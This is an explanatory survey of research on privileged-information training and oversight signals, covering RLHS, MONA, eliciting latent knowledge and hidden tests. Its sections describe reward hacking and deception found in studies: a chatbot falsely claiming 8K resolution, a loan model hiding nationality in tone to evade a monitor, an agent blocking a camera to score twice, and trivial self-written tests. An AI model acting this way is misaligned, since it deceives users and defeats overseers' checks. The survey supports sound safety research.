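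Suppose a student at the two doors listens half the time and otherwise opens a door at random. After listening, it always opens the right door. Its expected return is $0.5 \times 9 - 0.5 \times 45 = -18$ before it acts and 10 after it has listened. A critic with the history and the tiger's location estimates the benefit of listening as $-1 + 10 + 18 = 27$. A critic with only the tiger's location makes the same prediction before and after listening, because the tiger has not moved. These predictions cancel, so the estimated benefit is just the reward of −1 for listening and excludes the value of the information gained. If the student could also wait without listening, for a reward of −0.5, this critic's estimate would be higher for waiting than for listening.

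When the critic receives both the history and the hidden state, averaging the true values over the hidden states that could accompany a history gives the ordinary value of that history. An accurate critic's estimates are therefore correct on average for the student.

A reference answer is an easier case, because the problem already determines it. A perfect critic would make the same predictions with or without the answer, but a real critic can learn to make them more easily with it. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained language models using a critic that could receive both the problem and the answer, while the policy received only the problem.

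The first test used 1,460 math problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could already solve. Showing the critic the answer made its predictions more accurate and made the policy's training reward rise faster. Accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not used in training, also rose faster but peaked earlier and then declined. A correct expected gradient does not prevent this decline, because it is correct only for the training problems. Each problem appeared about 1,050 times over a full run, so a policy that learned faster could also start to overfit sooner. The method also replaced part of the final reward with the critic's predictions, so errors in those predictions could bias the updates.

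When Qi and colleagues trained the model on about 40,300 problems, the early peak did not recur, and a critic given the answer led to better AIME 2025 results than one without it. Official solutions helped a little, although they were available for only about 7,300 problems. In a test with rubrics, a critic given the rubric predicted scores more accurately, but the policy did no better. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple for the extra information to matter.

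As in RLSD, the hidden answer affects only the weights on tokens the student generated, so the critic cannot introduce a step the student never generates.

### Corrections that keep the secret

A teacher with privileged information can supply missing steps by correcting the student's attempts, provided that the corrections make sense without that information. Choudhury and Sodhi (2025), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, apply this idea to language-model agents in a method called LEAP. The student first trains on demonstrations and then attempts tasks. When it fails, a teacher reads the attempt together with privileged information, such as where objects are, and rewrites the student's reasoning and actions. The student trains on these corrections, and the cycle of attempts and corrections repeats.

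The teacher's instructions forbid it to reveal the hidden information. In one household task, the student needs a mug and chooses to look at the toaster. The hidden information is that the mug is on shelf 3. The teacher's correction gives the reason that mugs are often on shelves or in cabinets, and directs the student to shelf 1.

This correction still depends on the hidden information, since the teacher might have recommended a cabinet if the mug had been in one. But averaging such corrections over many games teaches the student where mugs usually are, which helps it search. An instruction to go straight to shelf 3 would be wrong in most other games.

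The student was Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was GPT-4o. On 134 new games in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the student's success rate rose from 65.7% to 91.0% after one round of corrections, fell to 83.6% after the next, and ended at 91.8%. Without the hidden information, GPT-4o succeeded in 65.7% of the games. When the teacher was instead a copy of the student with the hidden information, the student's success rate rose first to 82.1% and eventually to 91.8%.

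Choudhury and Sodhi prove that at least one of the trained students has an average reward per step of at least

$$\text{teacher's average reward} - H\,(\epsilon + \gamma).$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how far the teacher's actions are from those of the best policy available to the student, $H$ measures how hard it is to recover from mistakes, and $\gamma$ is the remaining training error. More hidden information can raise the teacher's reward, but it can also raise $\epsilon$.

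In a test of this trade-off, teachers used different amounts of privileged information. The student's success rate was 73.1% with the least, 91% with an intermediate amount and 5.22% with the most. Its success rate before any corrections was 65.7%, so corrections that rely too heavily on the hidden information can be much worse than none.

The right amount depends on the task, and the theorem does not show how to find it in advance. LEAP also relies on the teacher following its instructions. The training loss does not detect a correction that uses the secret but sounds like general advice, such as a plausible reason for checking exactly the right drawer.

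### Half of the solution

In LEAP, instructions limit how the teacher uses what it knows. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, instead removes part of the worked solution from the teacher's input. One copy of the language model reads the first half of the solution and another reads all of it. The student writes a response without either, and both copies compute probabilities for each next token. The target for the student is

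$$\log q_\lambda(a) = \log q_{\text{half}}(a) + \lambda\big[\log q_{\text{full}}(a) - \log q_{\text{half}}(a)\big] - C,$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Zhang calls this anchored residual guidance. The teacher with half of the solution provides the anchor, and $\lambda$ controls how much the rest of the solution moves the target. If there are two possible next steps, and the half-informed teacher gives one of them a probability of 0.1 and the fully informed teacher gives it 0.8, the target with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 0.4.

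The model often fails to use a long solution, which is one reason not to rely on the full solution. When the solution had fewer than 128 tokens, a model that could read all of it reached the right answer in at least one of four attempts on 90.18% of problems. For solutions of 768 to 1,024 tokens, it did so on only 9.09%. Longer solutions probably belong to harder problems, so length may not be the only cause. For the longest solutions, the model did better when it could read only half of the text.

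Zhang trained Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, on mathematics, programming, science and medical questions. The model scored 2.3 points higher on average with anchored guidance than when it copied the fully informed teacher. It also had 21.7% fewer "shortcut events", in which the model uses or refers to information that it does not have.

Most of those events therefore remained. The first half of a solution can still contain a choice that the student has no way to make, such as which of two substitutions to try in an integral. When $\lambda$ is above zero, the second half also still has some influence on the target. The tests covered single questions rather than agents that act over many steps, so they do not show how well the method would work where the student can look things up.

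### What each method needs

The available teacher often determines which methods an engineer can use. A shortest-path program cannot adapt to its student, and old recordings contain no labels for situations that nobody recorded.

| Method | Reward signal | Teacher that can label situations on request | Teacher that can learn | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised teacher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Teacher's and student's observations of the same moments |
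| RAIL | Yes | No | Yes | Teacher's and student's observations of the same moments |
| Blindfolded demonstrators | No | No | No | New demonstrations and a task that people can do with less information |
| ADVISOR | Yes | Usually, though one version uses recordings | No | A reward the student can find by exploring |
| Bayesian method | No | No | No | A simulator, a list of safe ways to explore and a prior over their cost |
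| Privileged critic | Yes | No | No | Hidden information during training, and some successful attempts |
| LEAP | Only to identify failures and choose the best student | Yes | No | A teacher that can use the hidden information without revealing it |
| Anchored residual guidance | No | Yes | No | Worked solutions that can be cut in half |

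## Oversight signals built on consequences or hidden evidence

A privileged critic uses hidden information to judge the student's own actions without supplying an action to copy. An overseer can use knowledge of the future in the same way, since anyone can score the student's forecast once the event has happened.

### Scoring forecasts by what happened

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model on such scores. The model gives an event the probability $p$ and later receives the reward

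$$y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose that the event happens in 70% of the cases that look alike to the model. The average reward is then $0.7\log p + 0.3\log(1-p)$. Its slope, $0.7/p - 0.3/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = 0.7$, so the best forecast equals the true frequency.

Copying decisions gives a worse result. Suppose the event is rain, a concert organiser can hire a tent for 10, and rain without a tent costs 100. Someone who knows the weather labels 70% of past days "hire" and the rest "don't hire". A clone trained on these labels hires the tent on a random 70% of days, for an average cost of $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 70 = 28$. An organiser with a forecast of 0.7 will hire the tent every time, because hiring costs 10 and not hiring costs 70 on average. If the tent cost 80, the organiser would never hire it.

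The forecast is safe because the model outputs a probability and somebody makes the decision afterwards. This doesn't require reinforcement learning. Turtel and colleagues point out that their reward is, on average, the likelihood of the outcomes, so ordinary cross-entropy training on "rain" and "no rain" would also lead to 0.7.

The forecasting model, Qwen3-32B, read a question about an event and news articles published before a cutoff date that preceded it, reasoned in text, and gave a probability. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news and determined what had happened, without seeing the forecasts. Training used GRPO with four forecasts for each of 5,120 questions, all about events after the end of Qwen3's original training data. The model was tested on 500 later questions from the same automated process as the training questions, and on 293 questions people had written for Metaculus,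 a forecasting site.

The table gives two measures of error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Calibration error measures how far the forecasts are from the actual frequencies.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, automated questions | Calibration error, automated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
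| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Training reduced the Brier score by 27% on Metaculus and 19% on the automated questions, and the trained model beat one seven times its size. But by the score used in training, the original model did slightly worse on both tests than always forecasting 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Some of the gain may therefore come from less overconfidence instead of better judgement about events. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generated the data, and they compare their model only with other Qwen3 models.

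A forecast that nobody acts on cannot change the event it predicts, so the model can earn a higher score only by forecasting better. Advice, however, influences both what people do and how they feel about it.

### Rating advice after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that helps customers choose among three products. The chatbot can read a table of features that the customer cannot see. If customers rate the conversation before they try the product, the rating depends on what they expect, and the chatbot can raise the rating with false promises. In one example, a chatbot trained on such ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

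Let $s$ be the true state of the world, including what the product is like, and $z$ the customer's state of mind after the conversation. If $U(s,z)$ is the expected benefit to the customer, then immediate and hindsight ratings approximate

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\big[U(s,z)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big].$$

The customer's beliefs $b(z)$ depend on what the chatbot wrote. The distribution $P$ comes from a simulator, which can predict outcomes without using the chatbot's claims. The chatbot can still affect the hindsight rating by changing what the customer buys, which is the purpose of advice.

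In RLHS, short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", the language model Llama 3.1 70B simulated the customer during training. It chose a product or declined to buy, was given some information about the result, and then picked which of two conversations it preferred. The chatbots were smaller Llama models, trained on 10,000 such comparisons for each kind of advice.

The researchers scored the true benefit as −1 for a purchase that failed the customer's requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. Ratings are also on a scale from −1 to 1.

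| Training | When the customer rated | Rating | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After an outcome simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Direct training on comparisons | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct training on comparisons | After an outcome simulated by the large model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

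Immediate ratings were almost perfect when the advice was worst. Even a weak simulator removed most of the problem. This fits the argument that the simulator's errors matter less if the chatbot cannot exploit them.

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and one trained with hindsight, on 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios. Right after deciding, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement, the average ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The true benefit was −0.16 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 0.43 for the one trained with hindsight, and the regret rates, based on whether buyers would return the product, were 64% and 23%.

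This is good evidence that immediate ratings can mislead, at least for purchases with one clear requirement. It is weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because a simulated customer supplied all the feedback. Another weakness is that people who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products. If the same is true in training, a chatbot could wrongly claim that no product is suitable, and no later evidence would contradict it. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots with full hindsight, which should expose such claims.

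They prove that longer hindsight brings the evaluator's comparisons closer to ones based on all future consequences. If benefits are discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, and each step's benefit varies by at most 1, the remaining error after $N$ steps is at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The theorem assumes that evaluators tend to prefer outcomes that really are better, so it does not cover outcomes that only look better.

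### Approving steps before the consequences

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, withhold from the training signal exactly what RLHS adds to it. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. In MONA, training chooses the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximises only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

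Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can think any distance ahead, but its approval must not depend on the action's actual consequences. The agent can then learn long plans, but only those whose steps the overseer considers useful.

The main experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same rewards at each step. The only difference was whether later rewards affected the training of earlier actions.

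In the coding task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a problem and then a program that had to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which poor programs could pass. This model got a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The task is somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

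In the loan task, a model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the synthetic data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of the cash flow only 70% of the time.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without using nationality, with average monitor penalties below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances as a concern. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model's score barely changed and was about as high as possible for a model that ignored nationality.

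The monitor probably did not cause this concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They suggest that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The result is good evidence that outcome rewards can teach hidden signals, but weaker evidence that penalties from a monitor do.

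The third task was a small grid in which an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and collected the reward twice. A MONA agent with accurate approval pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to do the task well.

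MONA works only if the approval does not itself depend on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, the approval for a rewritten application depended on the decision that a frozen copy of the decision model made when given that application. The model being trained learned again to convey nationality through tone, even though it received no credit for its own later decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA has limits. It doesn't discourage a single action that wins undeserved approval, such as a false claim that the overseer believes. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, experts at first thought a move by the Go program AlphaGo was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems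 of early 2025. They also cite Richard Ngo's objection that a model trained one step at a time could still learn to plan across steps. MONA removes the reward for such planning but cannot guarantee that the model won't learn it.

### Why the advice differs

MONA would not discourage the chatbot's claim about 8K resolution, because the claim is a single step that a customer who believes it would approve of at the time. Hindsight discourages the claim because the customer later finds out that the television is not 8K.

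Hindsight would do harm in the loan task, because an evaluator who saw which decisions were correct would prefer the rewritten applications that conveyed nationality, which led to more correct decisions. Foresight avoids this problem as long as the overseer sees no reason to approve of a strangely negative description of an English applicant.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that RLHS addresses flattery and similar one-step problems, but argue that for future systems with superhuman abilities it would be safer to use foresight and find other remedies for those problems. They rank sources of approval by how much each depends on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who approves only steps that would help with the overseer's own plan, but they expect that an overseer who predicts whether a step will be useful to the agent would be better for most purposes. Approval based on simulated outcomes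 ranks lower, and approval based on real outcomes makes the method equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

RLHS is closest to a simulation in which a person, not the agent, completes the task. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent could nudge this person into finishing a harmful plan without realising it. The frozen decision model in the loan task finished a harmful plan in this way.

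Better predictions do not necessarily solve the problem. In one of the paper's examples, an overseer asks a prediction market how well a rewritten loan application will score. The traders notice the hidden signal about nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer then approves the application without knowing why the predicted score was high.

Hindsight is most useful when the overseer can check the result and the model cannot tamper with it, as with the resolution of a television. If the model can reach a good result in ways the overseer would reject, showing the overseer more results can make training worse.

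### When the agent knows more than the overseer

Both methods work poorly when the agent has relevant information that its overseer lacks. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an overseer should therefore know at least what the agent knows. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem formally. An overseer gives action $y$ the score $B(y)$ and wants the agent to maximise the true value $U(y)$. Using this score works if $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ from the agent's point of view, which roughly means that the agent cannot predict the score's errors.

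An overseer who knows everything the agent knows can meet this condition. Let $I_A$ be the agent's information and $I_B$ the overseer's, and suppose that $I_B$ includes all of $I_A$. If the overseer scores each action by its expected value, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(y) \mid I_A\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid I_B] \;\big|\; I_A\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[U(y) \mid I_A\big].$$

Given what the agent knows, the action with the highest expected score is also the best action. This holds even when the overseer knows much more than the agent, so extra knowledge is less of a problem in a grader than in a demonstrator.

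The equality can fail if the agent knows something the overseer does not. Suppose an agent has to choose between two software patches to protect a network. After inspecting them, the overseer estimates that patch A has an 80% chance of being safe and patch B a 60% chance. The agent has found a flaw in A, and with that information the chances are 20% for A and 90% for B. Training on the overseer's scores teaches the agent to choose A.

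According to Arbital, the condition is hard to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. For instance, an agent that builds a Sudoku puzzle from a completed grid knows that a solution exists, but an overseer that sees only the puzzle may have to solve it to find out. The overseer also can't reject every action whose consequences it does not fully understand, because that would rule out almost every action.

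Knowing what a model has learned is still an easier requirement to meet than understanding everything it does. If a computer fits a straight line to some data, an analyst who reads the slope and intercept probably knows everything the line has captured, without having done the fitting. A large neural network has no comparably simple summary.

### Learning what the evaluator believes

An overseer could also ask the model what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a model to answer honestly. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video, the predictor may have computed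 that this would happen, even though the video does not show it.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can label only the easy cases, where they are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter fit these labels perfectly: a direct translator, which reports what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond, and a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. But if the camera shows a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

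If people sometimes make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and fakes fool them in 100. The direct translator disagrees with 1% of the labels, while the human simulator can match them all by repeating people's mistakes.

Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a capable system might fool them all. A later proposal was to favour reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video and the actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then depend on the internal state without being more truthful.

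These arguments describe ways training could go wrong, but they do not measure how often real models become human simulators. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for worst cases.

A weaker form of the problem can affect outcome labels. Turtel and colleagues note that their resolver's mistakes add noise but that the model cannot influence them. The model could still learn to predict mistakes that follow a pattern. If an event happens in 70% of similar cases, but a tenth of these occurrences are never reported in the news and the resolver marks them as not having happened, only 63% of the labels are positive. The best forecast under the training reward is then 0.63, although the event's probability is 0.70.

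### When both sides have private information

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses an overseer and an agent that each know something the other doesn't. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item at high speed. Only the robot can read its sensors, which show whether the shelf is safe, and only the operator knows how much accidents and delays matter.

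Let $O_\omega(o)$ be the probability of outcome $o$ when the shelf's condition is $\omega$, and $R_\theta(o)$ the value of that outcome to an operator with priorities $\theta$. The expected value of fetching the item is

$$f(\theta,\omega) = \sum_o O_\omega(o)\,R_\theta(o).$$

For this operator, fetching the item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, while stopping the robot is worth 0. She thinks the shelf is damaged with probability 0.3, so the expected value of fetching the item is $0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$, and she would allow it.

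The robot can ask for oversight, which carries a penalty of 100. If the operator treats the question as a formality, she still sees an expected value of 49 and lets the robot continue. The robot anticipates this, so it doesn't ask and fetches the item from a shelf it knows is damaged. If they instead agree that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged, the operator learns of the danger from the question and stops the robot.

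Under the agreement, asking is worthwhile if the probability $b$ that the operator would want to stop a dangerous retrieval exceeds $100/840 \approx 0.12$. The robot asks only when a shelf is damaged, so how often shelves are damaged does not affect this threshold. An operator who ignores the meaning of the question intervenes only if she already thinks damage is more than about 34% likely. With $b = 0.5$ and a 30% chance of damage, the agreement improves the average result by $0.3 \times (0.5 \times 840 - 100) = 96$.

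The operator could also learn from experience. A damaged shelf causes an accident in 90% of attempts and a sound one never does, so one attempt would usually reveal the damage, but by causing an accident. Tong also considers an operator who takes a question into account only from the next round on. Always asking when there is danger then beats never asking if $b$ exceeds the earlier threshold divided by the discount factor $\gamma$, which is about 0.13 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

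The game covers decisions during operation, not training. It assumes that the robot and the operator want the same outcome, so the robot has no reason to hide the damage. A robot trained on the operator's immediate ratings could learn to withhold warnings if they lowered its ratings. Even with shared goals, the robot's knowledge prevents accidents only if the operator understands its signal.

### Secret tests and visible cues

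A grader can also deliberately withhold information from the model, such as hidden tests for a program or a reference answer, which blocks some ways to cheat. In the MONA coding task, the model could see the tests. Farquhar and colleagues note that it could therefore have written a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. Hidden tests prevent this and provide a way to detect it.

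But a model can earn a high score without seeing the secret if something visible predicts it. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions. If it guesses on the rest, it gets 25% of those right and scores 55% overall. If the longest option is correct in 70% of those harder questions, a model that learns to choose it there scores $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 82\%$. Reward based on the secret answers teaches this habit, although it is useless on questions where length and correctness are unrelated.

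The loan task is experimental evidence of this effect. The model never saw the correct decision in its input, but nationality predicted it perfectly, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to use nationality. More accurate labels would not have helped, because nationality predicted the accurate labels. The score contained no information about which evidence the model was allowed to use.

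Whether a cue is a problem depends on the task. A forecaster should use any public information that predicts an event, while a lender may have to ignore information that predicts the outcome of a loan.

Secrecy also works less well when the model trains on the same questions repeatedly, because it can find the right answers by trial and error and memorise them. New questions reduce this risk, but the model can still learn to pick the longest option if they come from a source where that option tends to be correct.

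Making the options equally long would remove the cue. Evaluators can also test for a suspected cue by changing it and leaving everything else the same, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality. They knew what to change because they had built the cue into the data. With ordinary hidden tests, evaluators first have to suspect a particular cue.
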